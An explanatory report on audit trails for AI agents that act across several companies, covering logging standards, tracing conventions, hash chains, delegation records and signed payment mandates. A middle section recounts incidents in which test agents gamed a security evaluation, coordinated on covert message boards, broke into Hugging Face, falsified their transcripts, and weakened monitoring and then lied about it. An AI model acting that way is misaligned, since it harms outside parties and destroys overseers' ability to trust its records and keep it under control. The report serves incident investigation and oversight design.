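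The second draft, EN 18229-1, refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and is closer to the law. It covers how providers use risk management to choose which events to log, which events deployers need, what the instructions for use must contain, and the special rules for biometric systems.

Smith (2026) reported in June in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had become a final draft and that EN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the British copy of that standard's second draft, dated 28 May. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the ISO standard. If that date holds, providers will have less than six months before December 2027 to adapt to the final text.

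### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Many developers can already follow a job from one program to the next with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose libraries record what software does, mainly so that engineers can find faults. Its basic record is the span, which describes one operation and has a start time, end time and identifier. Each span also contains the identifier of the span that caused it and a trace identifier that the whole job shares. A program can pass the trace identifier to another program in a web header, even if a different company runs the second program.

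The project has been adding standard field names for generative AI since 2024. For a span that records a call to an agent, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets these levels:

| Level | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | the operation, such as `invoke_agent`; the AI provider |
| Required where available or applicable | the agent's ID, name and version; the model requested; the conversation ID; the data source; the type of error |
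| Recommended | the model that answered; tokens used; why the model stopped; settings such as temperature |
| Only if the user opts in | the messages given to the model |

These names are optional and keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of the five releases from 1.37 to 1.41. One change replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A monitoring screen that searches for the old name will show no activity from an updated program and won't report an error. Release 1.39 added conventions for MCP calls, and 1.41 separated calls to remote agents from calls to agents inside the same program.

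OpenTelemetry still labels its GenAI conventions "Development". It asks libraries that used version 1.36 or earlier to keep sending the old names unless the user chooses the new ones. This cautious default, the same as in MCP's TypeScript library, leaves two sets of names in use with no end date. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release by 21 August.

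Engineers often keep only a sample of their traces, because a tenth of them is enough to find out why a service is slow, but an auditor needs the trace of the specific task under review. If three companies each kept one trace in ten and chose independently, all three would have records of the same task only once in a thousand. OpenTelemetry's libraries can make every program follow the first program's decision about whether to keep a trace. If all three companies agreed to this, they would keep records of the same tasks, but nine tasks in ten would still leave no record.

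### Internet drafts

Several people have proposed formats designed for auditors from the start. Most have posted them with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic standards and lets anyone submit a draft. Every IETF draft, including *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (2026), carries a notice that drafts are valid for at most six months and should be cited only as "work in progress".

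*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a single record format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and the agent's level of trust. A hash chain links each record to the one before it. Firms could export the records to the log formats they already use. The abstract on the IETF's site cites the AI Act's logging duty as one reason for the format, and gives the duty's start as August 2026, a date the EU abandoned in July.

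*Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an IETF draft by engineers at Ericsson and the Fraunhofer research institutes, is less specific about fields but deals more directly with chains of delegation. It aims to let an investigator reconstruct everything from the user's intention to the final action, including delegations that change along the way. According to its abstract, existing records capture isolated events and do not consistently show who delegated what. Under the proposal, each company would write its own audit records and pass a shared "audit context" to the next.

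Companies have no duty to follow these drafts, and most drafts that individuals submit to the IETF never become standards. But these drafts show which fields are missing, in the view of people who have thought about agent audits.

### One task, three logs

Suppose Marlow allows its purchasing agent to spend up to 50 euros on delivery. The agent orders four bearings from Brandt's sales agent, which passes the delivery to an agent at a carrier, Weser Freight. The bearings arrive the next morning by express courier, and the delivery charge is 240 euros. Each company has logged its own part of the transaction.

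| Company | Time on its own clock | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow | 09:14:02.1 | ordered 4 bearings, delivery up to EUR 50 |
| Brandt | 09:14:03.4 | booked a carrier for an order |
| Weser | 09:14:01.9 | express to Leeds, EUR 240 |

Weser seems to have booked the courier before Marlow placed the order, so the clocks must disagree. If any two clocks can differ by up to two seconds either way, an investigator starting from Marlow's entry has to consider everything Brandt logged between 09:14:00.1 and 09:14:04.1. That is about 400 tasks if Brandt handles 100 a second. If Weser is equally busy, each of those tasks could match any of 400 bookings, which makes 160,000 possible pairs.

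Better clocks help, but not enough. If all three firms met the 50-millisecond limit that American brokers follow, two clocks could still differ by up to a tenth of a second in either direction, and about 20 tasks at Brandt would fit within that range.

The contents of the entries also narrow the search. If one order in fifty at Brandt is for this type of bearing, 8 of the 400 remain. If Marlow and Brandt both logged the A2A task identifier, Marlow's order matches exactly one task at Brandt. But Weser never sees that identifier, so Brandt's log has to connect Marlow's order with the booking at Weser. If Brandt did not record the connection, the trail stops at Brandt, just as a trail in the Consolidated Audit Trail stops at a bad link.

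If Marlow's agent creates a trace identifier and the other agents pass it on unchanged, as banks do with a payment's UETR, each log contains only one possible match. The identifier also links Marlow's entry to Weser's even if Brandt has lost its records, provided Brandt's agent passed it on.

The investigator now has the right three records but still doesn't know who chose the express courier. OpenTelemetry's fields supply some of the missing information.

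| Question | Where the answer would be |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | its name, ID and version, if the developer supplied them |
| Which model was behind it? | the model requested and, ideally, the exact one that answered |
| What was the agent told? | the messages, if that company chose to record them |
| Who gave it authority, and with what limit? | no field |

The exact model matters because a request may name only a model family, and the provider updates the version behind that name. An investigator who repeats the request a month later may be testing a different model.

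The instructions each agent received may settle the case. Suppose Brandt's agent received "delivery up to 50 euros" but wrote to Weser's agent "please deliver to Leeds as soon as possible", and Weser's agent did as asked. The paraphrase truncated the instruction. Software can detect truncation in a payment by comparing the fields, but here only someone who reads both texts will notice that the limit is missing.

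TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, makes the point about authority in a commentary on the conventions: they identify the software that ran, whereas an auditor wants to know who authorised it, under what constraints, and whether those constraints held. A delegation record for Marlow's order might contain:

```
trace      7c1e...
from       Marlow purchasing agent, on behalf of J. Hale, buyer
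to         Brandt sales agent
may        supply 4 bearings; spend up to EUR 50 on delivery
expires    2026-10-09
pass on    yes, with the same limits
```

If the same record had accompanied the task to Weser, Weser's booking software could have refused the 240 euros without needing a model to interpret a sentence.

### Hash chains and their limits

Marlow also worries that Brandt could edit its log after the complaint. A hash chain is the usual way to make a log tamper-evident. It relies on a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and there is no publicly known way to construct a second text with the same fingerprint. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened.

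```
1  task-58 accepted from Marlow     previous 0000   hash a91f
2  delivery limit read: EUR 50      previous a91f   hash 3c07
3  carrier booked                   previous 3c07   hash e5d2
```

The software computes each record's hash from the whole record, including the previous record's hash. If somebody at Brandt changes 50 to 500 in record 2, its hash changes from 3c07 to, say, 7b40. Record 3 still contains 3c07, so anyone who recalculates the chain can see that an earlier record has changed. Deleting record 2 also causes a mismatch.

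Brandt could then rewrite record 3 as well. A company that holds the whole log can alter one entry and recalculate the hashes of a million later ones in about a second on an ordinary computer. It can also delete the last few records, since no later record refers to them.

The protection therefore depends on someone other than Brandt holding a recent hash. Brandt might send its latest hash to Marlow with every reply, or post it to a log run by an independent operator. If Marlow has e5d2 on file, Brandt can no longer produce a different history ending at record 3. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) builds on this idea with an append-only log that the audited party does not control. That log covers only the creation, status changes and revocation of agents' identities, so it would show that Weser's agent existed but not what it booked.

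Sharif's format allows digital signatures. A signature shows that the holder of Brandt's key wrote a record, so Brandt cannot easily disown it and a stranger cannot forge it. But Brandt can still alter the log and sign the new version.

A hash chain cannot detect records that were false when the software wrote them, or records that were never written. Record 2 shows that the software logged the limit as read, but not that the model took the limit into account. If Brandt's agent had also asked a second carrier for a price without logging the request, the chain would still be intact. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) treats this as the central difficulty, since somebody has to demonstrate that the recorded behaviour is the actual behaviour.

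One partial remedy is to have the gateway that carries the agent's messages write the log, so that the agent cannot skip an entry or choose its wording. Another is to compare logs between firms, because a booking missing from Brandt's log would still be in Weser's. The *Proof-of-Behavior* draft at the IETF includes references between different agents' records, signed receipts, and a check of the agent's rules before it acts. European derivatives reporting also compares the two sides' records, and in both cases the comparison works only when the records can be matched.

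### What MCP, A2A and ACP cannot express

Developers might prefer to have such records built into the protocols. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined what five protocols provided in June 2026. They drew on organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems, and regulatory standards to identify six capabilities that a community of agents would need to make decisions together. They then read the specifications of MCP, A2A, ACP, ANP and ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard for registering agents on a blockchain. They rated each capability "supported", "partial" or "absent" according to what the specification itself defines, regardless of what a developer could build on top.

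| Capability | Protocols with partial coverage |
|---|---|
| Admitting members and removing them | A2A, ACP, ERC-8004 |
| Structured argument and challenge | ACP |
| Voting | none |
| Keeping a record of dissent | none |
| Passing a decision up to a human | none |
| Tamper-evident log that allows replay | MCP, ERC-8004 |

No protocol fully supported any of the six capabilities, and support was absent in 24 of the 30 combinations of protocol and capability. These gaps matter less in a case like Marlow's, because the researchers took several of the capabilities from parliamentary procedure. Their own example is five agents deciding together whether a system design meets compliance rules. A pacs.008 message has no provision for voting or dissent, and this causes no problems for payments. A2A's mark for human escalation also looks harsh, since its "authorisation required" state exists so that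 an agent can stop and ask. The researchers gave it that mark because nothing in the protocol defines when a decision must go to a person.

The audit result matters more here. MCP got its "partial" because its sessions kept track of a connection and its tool calls return structured replies. The July 2026 version removed sessions, so that result has probably weakened. ERC-8004 got its mark because the blockchain underneath it is tamper-evident, whatever people store there.

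A2A was marked "absent" on audit despite having a traceability extension. The extension adds correlation identifiers that let tracing tools connect the messages belonging to one job. In the example, this helps the investigator get from 400 candidates to one. The extension does not define a tamper-evident log or a way to replay what happened. It is one of four official example extensions, and a firm can support A2A without it.

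The paper distinguishes gaps that an extension could fill from those that need a new layer above the protocols. A2A extensions can add data, requirements, methods and states, so someone could define a standard delegation record or audit event without waiting for a new version of the protocol. The paper found that nobody had proposed a governance extension after more than six months. It describes MCP as a worse fit because agents would have to act as clients and servers at once.

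A log may not belong in a message protocol. ISO 20022 lets each bank decide how to store its records, and the law requires banks to keep them. The message only had to supply the reference. By that standard, A2A needs the trace identifier and the delegation record as compulsory fields, and can leave hash chains to other software.

### Tying an agent to a company

Even a complete delegation record for Marlow's order contains only names, which anyone can type. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the authority was validly granted.

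One proposal is to extend the verifiable LEI, or vLEI. This is a digitally signed form of the LEI, the company code that trading rules spread through finance. The foundation that oversees the LEI system launched it in 2022, originally so that companies and their officers could prove who they were online. Applied to an agent, it would work as a chain of signatures:

1. The foundation authorises an issuer.
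2. The issuer checks that Marlow exists and that its representatives are genuine, then signs a credential containing Marlow's LEI.
3. Marlow signs a credential for its head of purchasing, stating the role.
4. The head of purchasing signs one for the agent, stating what it may do and until when.

Brandt's software would verify each signature back to the foundation and check whether anyone had revoked a credential. The fourth step is new, while the first three deal with companies and people, as the vLEI already does.

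The credential would show that Marlow stands behind the agent, which an ordinary login token shows only to the service that issued it. It would not show that the agent stayed within its limits, or whether Marlow must pay if the agent exceeded them. The second is a question of contract law, which courts can often answer without new identifiers. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. The customer in that case knew which company to sue, but in a chain of three companies, much of the effort goes into finding the responsible one.

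Blycha and colleagues want to go further and register agents themselves as legal objects. Each agent would be tied to one or more legal persons and governed by contract terms that software checks each time the agent acts. They predict "broad economic instability" if governments do not act, but there is little evidence for this, and they list empirical testing of their design among the open questions.

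Both ideas face the problem that held back the LEI, which few companies wanted until a rule required it. Private individuals mostly cannot get an LEI, so a shopper's personal agent would need some other proof. The vLEI will probably be useful first between banks and large companies, which already have LEIs.

### Privacy, secrecy, cost and free text

The most common objection to detailed logs is that they record what people tell machines in confidence. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an earlier version of the conventions, requires any tool that records prompts and replies to let users turn this off, citing privacy as one reason. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law requires otherwise.

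Switching off the content also removes the sentence in which Brandt's agent dropped the limit. Sharif proposes logging a hash of each input and output while the company stores the text separately. If Brandt later provides the text, anyone can check it against the hash. If a customer asks Brandt to erase the text, Brandt can delete it without breaking the chain. When only a few messages are possible, such as "approve" and "refuse", a reader can hash each one and compare it with the log to reveal the message. Adding a random secret to each message before hashing it prevents this.

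A2A is designed to let agents work together without revealing their instructions or tools, which can contain company secrets. Brandt's instructions, for example, might include the lowest price it will accept. Companies need to share only identifiers and delegation records, and can keep the rest in their own logs until somebody with legal authority asks for it. The ISO draft similarly allows outsiders access to logs only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and later deletion. But this works only if someone has the power to demand logs from all three companies, as the SEC can with brokers, and Marlow has no such power over Weser.

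Even a bare identifier can reveal information. If Marlow asks three suppliers for quotations under one trace identifier, two of them could compare identifiers and discover that they are competing. Marlow can give each supplier a different identifier and keep the link between them in its own log, but the trail then depends on Marlow again.

Cost depends almost entirely on whether a company stores content. One example is Brandt's 100 tasks a second, or 8.64 million a day, with six months of storage at two US cents per gigabyte per month, roughly what cloud providers charge.

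| What Brandt keeps | Per task | After six months | Monthly cost at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten short records without content | 10 KB | 16 TB | about $320 |
| Every input to 20 model calls | 4 MB | 6,300 TB | about $126,000 |
| Only the new text in each call | 0.2 MB | 316 TB | about $6,300 |

The last row assumes that each call repeats nearly all of the previous one, as agents' calls often do. These figures leave out the cost of searching the data, which can exceed the cost of storing it. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry dropped logging each message as a separate event partly because long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to query. The ISO draft would have firms keep long-term only what the law requires.

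Some platforms keep much less than six months of logs. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) tested Agentverse, a hosting service with more than 36,000 registered agents, in early 2026. Users could fetch recent log entries but could not search them, and the platform kept no history beyond a rolling window. A company running a high-risk agent there would have to copy the entries out before the platform deleted them, or argue that the logs were never under its control.

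The last objection is that agents write to each other in ordinary language, so a complete log is unstructured text. An investigator could ask a language model to find every conversation in which a spending limit was dropped, but a person would have to check the results, because two models may disagree about whether "as soon as possible" overrides "up to 50 euros". Putting the amount, currency and expiry date in separate fields avoids that disagreement for those items and leaves the rest of the conversation as text. The hybrid address in ISO 20022 is the same compromise. Both depend on somebody filling in the fields, and Marlow's buyer may only have told the agent to keep delivery cheap.

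## What investigators could reconstruct from agent incidents in 2026

In July 2026 investigators had to work out what about 1,200 agents had done together, a much larger task than matching the three log entries in the bearings example. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another while they took a security test that required them to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving messages for one another in a service that OpenAI provided for installing software. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

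### What METR received

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators received a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files split into 1.2 million entries. They also received transcripts, each recording the commands one agent issued during a run, the results that came back and the reasoning the model wrote along the way.

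| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | about 80, then about 285 | about 150,000, then 1.2 million |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | 1.2 million |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much this search had missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to identify the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they could identify the agent for only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity, and invited the team back to work on a fuller set. With that set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to the agent responsible.

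The method resembles pairing derivatives reports, since the board and the transcripts are two records of the same event. But it can only test messages that were still on the board, so it cannot count messages that agents deleted or sent elsewhere.

The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

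### Who, when and why

The agents had chosen their own names. With the fuller set of transcripts, the investigators could trace almost any message to its author and follow work as one agent passed it to another. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received an assignment that started with the same coordinating agent.

The agents also had trouble with identity. On 13 July, one accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published signing keys and sent 429 signed messages. Signatures from the same key showed that one agent had written two messages, but nothing tied the key to anyone outside the board.

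Times were harder to establish than authors. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators instead estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates were accurate enough to follow a campaign over several days, but less useful for settling which agent first falsified a transcript. Three agents seem to have done so before the one whose method spread, but the investigators could not rule out an error in the estimated times.

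Investigators inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, software tagged 97 as wanting information about the scoring program, though the investigators did not have time to check the motive tags in detail. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did.

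A company in Marlow's position would rarely have this evidence, because AI providers commonly withhold a model's raw reasoning from customers. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty raw excerpts, citing its intellectual property.

The investigators do not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, though they suspect that an outside process shut them down. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access. The agreed scope did not include how the behaviour had developed in training.

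### Reading the records with AI

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even if they averaged only three million tokens, reading all 1,300 would take one person about a century of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

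GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. They did catch ordinary errors, such as one analysis agent missing a large amount of data and another reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code under an innocent description.

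The report came out on 26 August, just over six weeks after the break-in ended, whereas regulators took 21 weeks to publish their full findings on the 2010 flash crash. The comparison makes the agent records look better than they were, because nearly everything METR needed was at one company. METR relied on the two companies' own timelines for the technical course of the attack on Hugging Face.

### When the agent can change its own log

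Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. These entries recorded one command and its result when the computer had run something else. All the cases that investigators found were small, obvious tests, with the preparations visible earlier in the same transcript, but the investigators could not rule out subtler cases. Agents also tried to delete or rewrite past entries, but seem to have failed because the files they could reach were not the ones OpenAI relied on.

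OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, states that none of the attempts the company saw to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two reports may describe different logs or different runs. Either way, someone who read only OpenAI's report would have had no reason to doubt the transcripts.

A hash chain would not have caught these entries, because they were false from the start. Brokers can file false reports too, but Birch's report of an order has to agree with Ashby's and with the exchange's. In the July test, the agent acted on the same machine that reported what happened.

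The agents, who had read a paper about the test, were motivated by a belief that a grader would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents showed little interest in deceiving people, and the investigators found no sign that they tampered with their written reasoning. An agent that believes a log will decide its score has a reason to alter it, so developers would do well to keep the auditors' copy separate from whatever the grader reads.

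Agents can also damage records without setting out to cheat. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases, disclosed by OpenAI in October, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might just have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation. Anthropic has also published case studies that include an agent altering records and another mislabelling a transcript.

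### Messages outside the agreed channel

Stock traders can talk privately, but a share trade still leaves a report in the Consolidated Audit Trail. The agents at OpenAI had no comparable point where their activity had to be recorded. They did not send their messages over A2A or any other agreed protocol, so none of the messages would have carried a trace identifier even if A2A had required one.

OpenAI replaced the compromised service on 6 July, but agents had a new board running on 8 July. Some also exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages sent through its own software service, but that figure excludes anything sent elsewhere.

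Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had also used a German wiki as a message board. Outside researchers who investigated found that when moderators started deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities linked to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. The researchers could study the episode without OpenAI's permission because the messages were on somebody else's website.

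METR could match messages to authors because the transcripts recorded every kind of action, including ones nobody had thought of as communication. A logging standard for agents therefore has to cover everything an agent sends out of its environment, whatever the protocol.

### How long it took to tell anyone

The Hugging Face break-in ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

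Investigators found the link on 20 July, after a new alert at OpenAI. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. These happened to serve as shared identifiers, but a more careful attacker would not have left them.

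| Incident | When it happened | When the affected organisation learned whose agent it was |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | September |
| Philadelphia police tip site | July | about two months later |

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the Medicare dates. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) cover the Philadelphia case, in which Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders. Hugging Face was probably quicker because it had noticed the intrusion itself and had something to compare. The police had the tip in their own system but had marked it as spam.

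OpenAI had earlier warnings in its logs. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, an alert led responders to agents using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the service. They made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at that point. Better records would not have fixed this, since the people who read the existing records had already identified the board.

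OpenAI has since widened its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. It says the present system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, though that estimate benefits from hindsight. The more important change is probably a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule might have stopped the test after the June alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape its test environment before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person.

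A company can find past incidents in old transcripts once it knows what to search for. Nine days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic announced that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It had reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

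### What an outside record-keeper could have added

Records held outside OpenAI would have settled some of METR's doubts with little effort. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had obtained administrator rights over the machines that ran it. The investigators saw no successful deletions but could not rule them out. If an independent operator had received a hash of each hour's new entries, the investigators could have checked the copy against the hashes.

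An outside list of the runs that had used that part of the service would have been even more valuable. With it, METR could have seen on its first visit that it had only about a fifth of the relevant transcripts, instead of finding out through sampling a week later. The operator would not have needed the transcripts, which contain OpenAI's trade secrets and other people's passwords.

The log's operator would have to be outside the company's own administration. On 19 July, agents obtained hundreds of stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials, but they might have been able to access a log that another department kept on the same systems.

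The October cases call for something like the heartbeats in a FIX session. If each monitor sent a signal to the outside operator every minute, the operator would know when one had stopped sending. The operator would notice loosened settings on a running monitor only if the signal also included a hash of those settings.

None of this would have explained the agents' motives or captured what they wrote on other people's websites. METR also had no power to demand an outside log, whereas the SEC can demand records from brokers. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, but OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, which left out the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to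 discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgements in drafting.

According to The Decoder, METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work.

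## What could move agent developers to common standards

METR could call on AI companies to log incidents, but it could not penalise those that refused. Financial firms seldom changed their message formats just because someone asked. They changed them when a network, a law, a cost or a large partner gave them a reason to, and each of these has some counterpart for agents.

| Inducement in finance | Nearest counterpart for agents | Strength in December 2026 |
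|---|---|---|
| Shared operator with membership rules | protocol foundations | weak |
| | cloud platforms | moderate |
| | card networks | strong, but only for card payments |
| Legal deadline | EU AI Act; government purchasing | weak |
| Charge for the old format | cloud fees for outdated software | possible |
| Change in who bears losses | card rules on agents' purchases | weak |
| Translation | libraries and gateways that handle several protocols; language models | strong |
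| Start between two large partners | OpenAI with Stripe; Google with Shopify | moderate |

### Networks, laws and fees

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP and A2A, doesn't carry messages, so unlike SWIFT it cannot reject those that don't meet its specifications. A cloud company could refuse to run agents that lacked a signed card or a trace identifier, but customers who disliked the rule could move to another cloud.

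Companies that filter traffic on its way to websites may have more power. In October 2025, Cloudflare, one of the largest, helped Visa launch a method for recognising agents. According to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from the card-dispute firm Chargeflow, Mastercard's equivalent lets such a company check an agent's signature before the request reaches the shop, so the shop needs no new code. If these companies blocked unsigned agents by default, developers would probably start signing within weeks. But unlike the banks that elected SWIFT's board, agent developers have no vote at Cloudflare.

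Neither the EU nor the United States has set a date by which agents must use a common format. The AI Act's logging duties start in December 2027, cover only high-risk systems and let each provider choose the format.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government agency for measurement and technical standards, is responsible for this work. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative backs standards written by industry, supports open-source protocols, and funds research on agents' security and identity. In the same month, another part of NIST asked in a concept paper how organisations could apply existing standards such as OAuth to agents, limit their authority and trace their actions. Auditors would ask the same questions, but NIST cannot require companies to adopt the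 answers.

Government purchasing can make NIST's work binding in practice. American federal agencies must use encryption products that have passed testing against a NIST standard, so vendors that want government business get their products tested. A similar rule could require every agent system an agency buys to include a delegation record. The rule would quickly affect the large AI companies, since most of them want government contracts, but not a carrier such as Weser Freight.

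Fees for old formats are easiest to imagine on cloud platforms. Amazon already charges six times its normal hourly fee to run versions of Kubernetes, a program for managing servers, after their standard support ends. A cloud company could also charge extra for servers that use versions of MCP from before July 2026, and the fee would cover the cost of maintaining the old code. But nobody could charge firms that run the old versions on their own machines.

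### Two partners and several protocols

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe came closest to starting a standard the way Fidelity and Salomon Brothers started FIX. Their Agentic Commerce Protocol (unrelated to IBM's ACP) lets an agent in ChatGPT pass an order to a shop with a token that works only for that shop and that total. The agent never handles the card number. OpenAI used the protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT, then dropped that feature in March 2026 and left checkout to the shops. Shops can still use the protocol.

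The partners had less leverage than Fidelity because brokers who refused FIX risked losing their best customers' orders, while a large shop can still sell to people directly. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents altogether.

Google, Shopify and others have built a rival, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers everything from search to checkout. Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes. This competition risks the splintering that Farrell and Klemperer describe. PYMNTS's *There's a New Standards War Brewing Around Identity, Data and Payments* points out that a protocol succeeds only when others adopt it, which can depend on its owner seeming neutral. Seeming neutral is hard for a company that also sells the agent.

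Translation between protocols makes a common standard less urgent. Since April 2026, Visa has been testing a service that accepts four of the competing protocols, including OpenAI's and Google's. A shop can connect once and let Visa handle the differences. As with Swift's conversion service, each firm can safely choose any format, but none has much reason to give up its own.

### How a signed mandate works

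The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, provides the delegation record that A2A lacks. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker, so ordinary code does all the checking, without a language model. Suppose J. Hale, the buyer at Marlow, wants four bearings from Brandt and will be away when they come back into stock.

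1. Hale's agent drafts "open mandates", which are lists of limits on what it may buy and pay.
2. A separate program, which must not use a language model, shows Hale the limits, and Hale signs them. The signed text includes the agent's own public key.
3. Brandt sends the agent a signed offer with the goods, the price and the delivery charge.
4. The agent writes "closed mandates" for that offer and signs them with its key.
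5. Brandt's software tests the offer against each limit on the goods. Hale's digital wallet tests the payment limits before it releases a card token.
6. Brandt and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The two documents that Brandt checks might look like this:

```
Open Checkout Mandate                 signed by J. Hale
  4 x bearing 6204
  delivery: at most EUR 50
  agent key: 9d2c...
  expires: 2026-10-09

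Closed Checkout Mandate               signed with key 9d2c...
  offer: hash 51ae...   (goods EUR 72, delivery EUR 35)
```

The hash ties the agent's signature to one exact offer. If Brandt's offer had included the 240-euro courier, Brandt's own software would have had to refuse the order. The process is simpler when Hale is present, because Hale signs the exact offer and no open mandate is needed.

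Each kind of limit needs a name, a schema and a rule for testing it. Hale cannot sign a limit on delivery charges if nobody has defined that kind of limit. AP2 therefore depends on a small shared dictionary, much as ISO 20022 does.

The limit also reaches Brandt but not Weser's agent, because AP2 does not yet cover one agent delegating to another. Weser's agent would still book the express courier, and Brandt would have to pay the difference, which would at least give Brandt a reason to pass the limit on next time.

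For most online payments, European payment law requires the payer's bank to link the customer's approval to a specific amount and payee. In this design, a signature on an exact offer meets that requirement, but one that Hale gives before anybody knows the price may not.

### What the schemes settle

| Scheme | What the customer approves | What the shop receives | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
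| AP2 | an exact offer, or limits | signed mandate | left to each payment network |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | the purchase | token for one shop and one total | the shop handles refunds and disputes |
| Visa | instructions with an expiry date | token and signed agent identity | the cardholder answers for a registered agent |
| Mastercard | the intended purchase, which the scheme records | token for a registered agent | public rules do not mention agents |

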